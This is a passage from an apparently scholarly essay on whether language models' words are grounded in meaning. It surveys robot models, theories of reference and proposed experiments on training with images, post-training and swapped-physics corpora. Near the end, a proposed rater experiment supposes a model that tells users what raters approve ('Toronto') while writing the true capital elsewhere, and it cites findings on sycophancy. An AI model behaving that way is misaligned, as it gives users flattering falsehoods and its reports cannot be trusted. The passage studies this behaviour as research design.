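In this experiment, however, the "environment" consists of notes that people wrote. The heads connect one word to another, so the network has learned something like a translation between two vocabularies, not a connection to horses. Wu and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the notes with image patches, using a vision network that had never been trained on text, and the links appeared there too. This version is much better evidence about grounding. It explains how a model uses what is in a picture to choose a word, but not what makes the patches represent a horse in the first place.

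Other researchers doubt that adding pictures will lead to deep understanding. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) treats understanding as a matter of degree and assumes that current ways of adding senses to language models produce only shallow understanding. It also defines deep understanding as human-like, so a machine that understood the world well in some other way would not count.

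### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models go beyond captions by producing movements. Examples from 2025 include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on images, then train it on recordings of a person steering a robot through a task. At each moment in a recording, the model receives the camera images and an instruction such as "put the spoon in the drawer", and it learns to predict the person's next movement.

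This connects the word "spoon" to reaching for spoons. But the training rewards the model for moving as the person moved, whether or not the spoon ends up in the drawer, so the model is not yet learning from success. Late in 2025, Physical Intelligence described a model that also learned from its own attempts at tasks such as assembling boxes and making espresso. Its training made movements more likely if they brought the robot closer to finishing the task. The company reported that this more than doubled the robot's rate of completing some of the hardest tasks.

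A robot that learns from attempts gets physical feedback that captions lack. If it mistakes a fork for a spoon and tries to scoop coffee with it, the coffee falls through, whatever anyone thinks a spoon is and even if every caption in its training data called forks "spoons". When a robot folds a cardboard box, someone may still have to judge whether the finished box is acceptable, but success also depends on whether the cardboard folds. This kind of learning is close to what Harnad describes as learning by trial and error to do the right thing with the right kind of thing.

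Training a robot to follow instructions grounds only the words that affect whether it succeeds. Xie and Alanwar tested whether robot models use their instructions. In some scenes, the objects allowed several tasks, and only the instruction specified which one to do. The model carried out the instruction on 97% of trials. In other scenes, the layout of the objects was enough to identify the task during training. When the experimenters then gave a different instruction, the model never followed it. A model trained on both kinds of scene performed about the same, following the instruction on 98% of trials in the first kind and 0% in the second. Another model, π0.5, followed the changed instruction on 28% of trials, but on 42% it completed neither the old task nor the new one.

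A model that ignores the word "spoon" has not connected it to spoons, even if it handles them skilfully. Training a model to act successfully on what it perceives can therefore ground a word only if misunderstanding the word sometimes makes the model fail. Designers can arrange this by giving different instructions in the same scene, so the result is more a criticism of how people build these datasets than of the method.

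Some researchers think a body is unnecessary. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence needs symbols consistently linked to things outside the symbols, and an environment where actions have consequences, but that this environment can be digital. They imagine a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set amount of money. If a sale fails, the agent can learn that it was wrong about a customer. The argument is persuasive for words such as "file", "price" and "password", whose referents exist in that environment, but less so for words such as "spoon". Ma and Narayanan answer a similar worry by saying that physical intuition is not necessary for intelligence. That may be true, but Harnad's problem also covers words for physical things.

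No robot of 2026 is close to passing T3, which requires handling everything a person can. Yet Harnad's dictionary study suggests that grounding could start with far less. Suppose a robot built on a language model learned to recognise and deal with the referents of the thousand or so words in one of the smallest sufficient sets. By his account, definitions could then ground the rest of its vocabulary, and the model would already have learned those definitions from text. Harnad insists that grounding has to proceed from the bottom up, and says that a model that begins with words cannot acquire it from words alone. But the test he proposed in 1990 covers what a system can discriminate, identify and describe, regardless of the order in which it learned to do so, so a robot that learned words before it learned to recognise their referents could pass.

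## Which evidence about trained models could decide the question?

A robot that recognised and handled the things its words name could satisfy Harnad's test of grounding. Those abilities might not satisfy someone who thinks meaning requires communicative intent, and someone who accepts inherited reference would say that a text-only model's words can refer without them. People can agree on every fact about how a model works and still disagree about whether its words mean anything because, as Millière and Buckner point out, assumptions about meaning determine which evidence counts.

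The table lists what would count as evidence about a model trained on text under each account. The last row covers the view that even a complete description of what causes what, inside and outside the model, would leave open whether the model means anything. Someone might hold this view because they think that meaning requires conscious experience and that no causal fact settles which systems are conscious.

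| Account | Evidence that the model has meaning | Evidence that it lacks meaning | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent | A state settles what the model will convey before it writes, and changing the state changes the message | Replies depend only on what usually comes next, whatever the listener needs to know | Inside the network, plus a definition of "intent" |
| Conceptual role | The model draws the inferences that belong to a word, even in unfamiliar cases | The inferences fail when the wording changes | Inside the network |
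| Structural match | Internal states match the structure of a real thing, and the model succeeds because of the match | The match is only with word statistics, or the model does not use it | Inside the network, compared with the world |
| Inherited reference | The model's words descend from people's words in a way that preserves reference | Something breaks the chain, such as a missing intention | Training history and social setting |
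| Selection for carrying information | Training kept a state because it carried information about a thing | Training kept the state for another reason, or as a by-product | Training history |
| Sensorimotor grounding | The system can recognise and deal with what enough of its words refer to | It can only relate words to other words | The network together with its sensors and body |
| No causal fact suffices | None | None | A definition |

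Researchers can test claims about conceptual role and structural match on a finished network, as they did with Othello-GPT. Claims about inherited reference and selection also require evidence about the network's past, since Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two networks with identical weights could differ in content because of their histories. A network's past is far easier to study than a frog's evolutionary history, because developers can save copies of the network during training and keep every rating it received, although companies rarely publish these records.

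A text-only model fails Harnad's standard by design, so applying the standard requires no experiment, and the dispute is about whether the standard is right. Experiments are even less relevant to the view in the last row. That view could still be true, but its defenders cannot cite a model's mistakes as evidence for it.

### Mistakes in reading the evidence

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating a model's training objective as a full description of what the model does. People commit it when they offer the slogan that a model "just predicts the next word" as proof that the model represents nothing. Natural selection favors frogs that leave more offspring, but that doesn't mean frogs cannot detect flies. Treating the objective as a full description also ignores post-training. Bender and Koller do not commit this fallacy in their main argument,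 which is about how much information the training data contain.

People make a different mistake when they infer competence from performance, assuming that a system that gives good answers has the ability a person would use to give them. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. Language models produce text that is not in their training data, so they do not work like that, but they may rely on cruder cues than their answers suggest.

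Li and Yu (2022), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found that the models of the time could set aside real-world knowledge when given a false supposition, but most seemed to do this by following simple word cues. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023), a different paper with the same main title, includes a control for this. If a model reads "if cats were vegetarians" and then prefers "cabbages" to "fish" as cat food, it may have followed the supposition, or the word "vegetarians" may just have made "cabbages" more probable. The control keeps the supposition but then states what families feed cats in reality. "Fish" is now correct, and a model that follows the cue will still lean towards "cabbages".

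Poor performance can also mislead. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of questions, even if it could complete a sentence stating the answer.

Contamination also spoils a test: if test items appear in the training data, a model can repeat the answers. New items help, but they may closely resemble old ones. A better remedy is to control the training data. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which researchers trained models only on text where subjects and verbs are next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, which they cannot have copied from an example.

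### Asking a model about an invented word

Researchers can try to avoid contamination by using an invented word. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) told language models about an unknown object called "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. Oka asked the models to suggest ideas for a story about kluben, say what inner traits its warmth and elasticity would express if it had emotions, and explain the connection between its warmth and its absorption of light.

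Oka tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, and each answered five times. ChatGPT-4o graded the answers, giving up to 10 points each for understanding, introspection, creativity, logic, style and fit with the context. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 56.6 out of 60, and ChatGPT-4o itself averaged 53.4. Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft, scored zero. Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to answer the symbol grounding problem.

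But these scores are very weak evidence about grounding. No kluben exists, so the word has nothing to refer to and no answer can be wrong about it. The prompt explains "kluben" with words such as "warm" and "soft", and whether a model's uses of those words are about anything is the original problem. A learner who had somehow become fluent in Chinese from Harnad's dictionary could write an excellent story about kluben and earn the points for creativity and style. ChatGPT-4o also graded its own answers along with the others. Oka hid the models' names, but ChatGPT-4o might still have favoured writing like its own, and there were no human grades to compare.

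Scores on such a test can easily mislead. The base version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters averaged 10.4, and the post-trained version averaged 50.2. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, and this prompt consists of instructions, so the difference does not show that post-training grounded the model's words.

Researchers could run a more informative test based on Harnad's zebra example. They would describe an unfamiliar object in words, then ask a system with a camera to pick out the real object from several similar ones.

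### Pavlick and Lyre on method

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that most verdicts about models have come too early, because neither successes nor failures reveal much about a model's competence until researchers have characterised the representations and processes behind them. She admits that this is a higher standard than people have to meet, since nobody can inspect a brain so closely, but she applies it equally to claims that models understand and claims that they do not. In one study she cites, researchers edited what a model had stored about Pierre Curie so that his field became medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements changed too. This suggests that several predictions depend on the same stored information, whereas a correct answer about Curie could come from an isolated memory.

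Pavlick also says that a mapping between a text-only model and a grounded one would show that grounding makes no difference to a model's concepts, if the mapping preserved every concept and relation. Any computation in one model could then take place in the other, so the two sets of concepts "might as well be the same". This is a good test if meaning is conceptual role, but it would not settle what the words refer to, because Newman's objection applies to perfect matches as well as rough ones.

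The philosopher Holger Lyre starts from theories of meaning instead. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, compares five ways to find out whether a model's words mean anything:

| Method | Lyre's assessment |
|---|---|
| Observe its behaviour | Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour |
| Ask it whether it understands | ChatGPT denied "true comprehension", but its answers seemed to reflect how OpenAI had trained it to talk about itself |
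| Ask it to explain its performance | The explanations may be untrustworthy |
| Examine its mechanisms | Worth doing, but large networks are hard to interpret |
| Apply theories of meaning to it | The most promising method |

Using the last method, Lyre distinguishes functional grounding (the roles of words within the system), social grounding (taking part in a community's use of language) and causal grounding (links to the things words refer to), each of which comes in degrees. He finds that models have reasonable functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding through text written by people, and concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense.

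Lyre is right that a theory has to come first, because probing a network can't settle whether conceptual role is enough for meaning. But his main argument is that models develop internal models of the world, and the evidence for this comes from examining networks, so his method depends on the kind of work Pavlick recommends. His scale also settles part of the dispute by definition, since it counts relations among words as one kind of grounding, while Harnad would say they provide none.

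### Training with and without images

If a text-only model does worse than people on questions about the physical world, something other than its lack of grounding may be the cause. Pavlick says a fair comparison needs two models trained on identical language, only one of which also receives non-linguistic input.

Researchers could train three networks of the same design on the same captions in the same order. One would receive only the captions, one would also receive the matching pictures, and one would receive the pictures shuffled among the captions, to check that any benefit comes from what the pictures show. All three would answer written questions about visual properties, such as the colour of bananas, and about other properties, such as their price. The researchers would also use a few labelled pictures to connect each network to an image model, and count how many words beyond those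 labels the network could apply to new pictures.

Defenders of conceptual role, such as Piantadosi and Hill, should expect the written answers to differ mainly on words whose role includes how something looks. If text and perception share a structure, the text-only network should need very few labelled pictures to catch up. Harnad would expect only the network trained with matching pictures to recognise anything before the labelled pictures are introduced, and equal scores on the written questions would not persuade him otherwise. Coelho Mollo and Millière give images no special status, so they would ask what training had selected each network's states to do. Bender and Koller accept captioned pictures as a partial source of meaning and should expect them to help. If the networks inherit reference, "banana" refers to bananas in all three.

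Several groups have run versions of this experiment. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small networks on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captions, with and without the pictures. The pictures helped the networks judge how related two words are and predict features, such as that elephants are large, but almost only when data were scarce. The benefit was clearest when the network received each word of a caption separately, as a label for the picture. Pictures added little when the network received whole captions, and networks trained with the CLIP method did worse with whole captions than with single words. At the largest scale, networks trained on captions alone did as well as those that also received pictures, or better. *Language with Vision* (2022) similarly found that pictures substantially improved word embeddings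 trained on small collections of text, but considered pictures unnecessary for models trained on enormous amounts.

The result depends partly on how researchers combine pictures and words. *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024) used a different training method and found that the benefit for relatedness and features lasted up to the largest scale it tested. Pavlick and her colleagues found no difference between models trained on cooking videos with and without the visual information, but she does not count this as evidence for her own view, because they may have combined the visual information and the text badly.

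*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) gave a network visual information only through its initial word embeddings, which are usually random numbers. For words that label parts of photographs, Bylinina averaged an image model's vectors for those parts and used the averages as the words' initial embeddings. The image models had learned from pictures without captions, so these initial embeddings contained no information from language. All later training used only text, about 10 million words of it.

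Across nine versions, the visual start improved scores on a test of objects' properties by an average of 1.3 percentage points but had no consistent effect on grammar. Bylinina then tested pairs such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", where the network should assign the true sentence a higher probability. The visual start raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in all three repetitions, with the largest gain for colour. But the words with pictures are also common, and when Bylinina compared pairs of similar frequency, those with pictured nouns improved no more than those without. The improvement may therefore not come from the pictured words.

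Overall, pictures seem to help models a little in learning what things are like, especially when there is little text. This suggests that a large body of text contains much of the same information. It does not show whether information from text can make a word refer to something.

### Before and after post-training

To test Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that rewards for accuracy select states for the information they carry, researchers could make three copies of one base model. They would reward one copy for correct answers and another for short answers, whether correct or not, and leave the third unchanged. All three would complete sentences such as "The capital of Australia is", which a base model can do without following instructions.

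In each copy, the researchers would look for one state that carries information about where a country's government sits and another that carries information about its most famous city. They would then change each state and measure how much the answer changed. They would also need to test the probes used to find these states on reworded and negated sentences. Millière and Buckner report that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, and that the probes did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that tends to accompany truth, not truth itself.

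If the selection argument is right about real networks, rewards for accuracy should make the answers depend more on the government state, and rewards for brevity should not. If the base model's answers already depend on that state just as strongly, this would fit the more tentative argument that next-token prediction can select states too. It would also fit the conceptual role and structural match accounts, which do not require post-training for meaning. If reference is inherited, "Canberra" refers to the city in all three copies. Harnad would expect no change that matters, since none of the copies can recognise a city. People who require communicative intent would look for a new state that tracks what a listener wants to know, and training on dialogues is more likely to produce one than either reward.

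Even the clearest result would show only that a model meets the selection account's condition, leaving open the theoretical question of whether meeting it is enough for meaning.

### A world where heavy things float

Another experiment would train a model on text about a world in which heavy materials float and light ones sink, so stones drift across ponds and people make anchors out of cork.

To change the world that an ordinary corpus describes without changing its language, researchers have to rewrite the facts about stones and cork but keep sentences such as "things that float stay on the surface". Exchanging "float" and "sink" throughout the corpus would only rename the two words. If each word is a single token and the researchers also exchange the words' starting vectors, training would go through exactly the same calculations as before, and the finished network would be identical except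 for which word goes with which vector.

The most useful test item is a material that behaves differently from similar materials. Ebony, for example, is denser than water, unlike most woods. Researchers would remove every sentence about ebony in water from the training text and keep those that describe it as heavy.

| Training text | Answer copied from other woods | Answer worked out from weight |
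|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | Ebony floats | Ebony sinks |
| Swapped world | Ebony sinks | Ebony floats |

A model that gave the answers in the right-hand column would be doing more than extending what it had read about pine and oak. The researchers could then edit its internal representation of ebony's weight and see whether its answers changed.

On the conceptual role account, success would count equally for both models. The swapped model would fare differently on the other accounts. Its internal structure would match a world that does not exist, and its states could not have the function of carrying information about floating stones, because no floating stone ever affected the text. If reference is inherited, its word "ebony" still refers to ebony, and "ebony floats" is false. Harnad would call both models ungrounded, and Bender and Koller would say that neither intends to tell anyone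 anything. The swapped model is therefore a useful control. If it reasons as consistently as the ordinary model and responds to the same edits, consistent reasoning and successful edits are not enough to show that a model's states are about the actual world.

The closest precedent, *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025), changed grammar instead of facts. It trained models on English and Japanese text in which software had systematically swapped words, and linguists checked samples by hand. The samples included sentences that the software should have left alone, to catch unnecessary changes. The researchers warn that one wrongly identified link between words can cause two or more errors. Changing facts would need even more checking, because a single overlooked sentence about a sinking stone would show the model how stones ordinarily behave. Patel and Pavlick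 avoided this problem by describing their rotated worlds in the prompt, but their models had still learned from text about the ordinary world.

### When raters approve of false answers

Researchers could test whether a model's states track the truth or the raters' approval by using simulated raters whose mistakes they control. One set of ratings would always favour the true capital, and another would contain random mistakes. A third would contain as many mistakes as the second, but all about countries such as Australia and Brazil where another city is more famous than the capital. The researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set, then test it on similar countries that the ratings did not cover. They should also test the original model, since Sharma and colleagues found that a model can be sycophantic before any reinforcement learning.

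On the selection account, only the concentrated mistakes should favour a state that tracks what raters approve. Suppose that the third copy does learn to call famous cities capitals, and says "Toronto" for Canada. Further questions could reveal what has changed:

- If it says that Canada's parliament meets in Ottawa, and it calls Toronto the capital in every context, the role of "capital" has shifted towards "most famous city".
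- If it says that the parliament meets in Toronto too, it has acquired a false picture of Canada.
- If it tells users "Toronto" but writes "Ottawa" when it completes an encyclopedia article, it has learned what raters like to hear.

A defender of conceptual role would say the word changed meaning only in the first case. If words inherit their reference from the community of speakers, "capital" still means capital in all three cases, at least until that community changes its use, and the answer "Toronto" is false. People who require communicative intent would be interested in the third case, because the model's choice of words would depend on its audience, but they could still deny that it intends anything. Harnad would regard all three as changes in ungrounded symbols. Someone who relies on structural match would ask whether the model succeeded because of a pattern of real capitals or a pattern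 of famous cities.

Millière and Buckner describe a further check for whether a wrong answer comes from a wrong representation. When a model prints "Toronto" as Canada's capital, researchers first use a probe to find out which city the model's state for the capital indicates. If the state indicates Toronto, they change it to indicate Ottawa. If the model then prints "Ottawa", this is evidence that the mistaken state caused the mistaken answer. If the state indicated Ottawa all along, the model represented the capital correctly and something later in the network produced "Toronto". Millière and Buckner say that the check works only once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness. For example, if the state's function is to track what raters approve, then "Toronto" was the right value.
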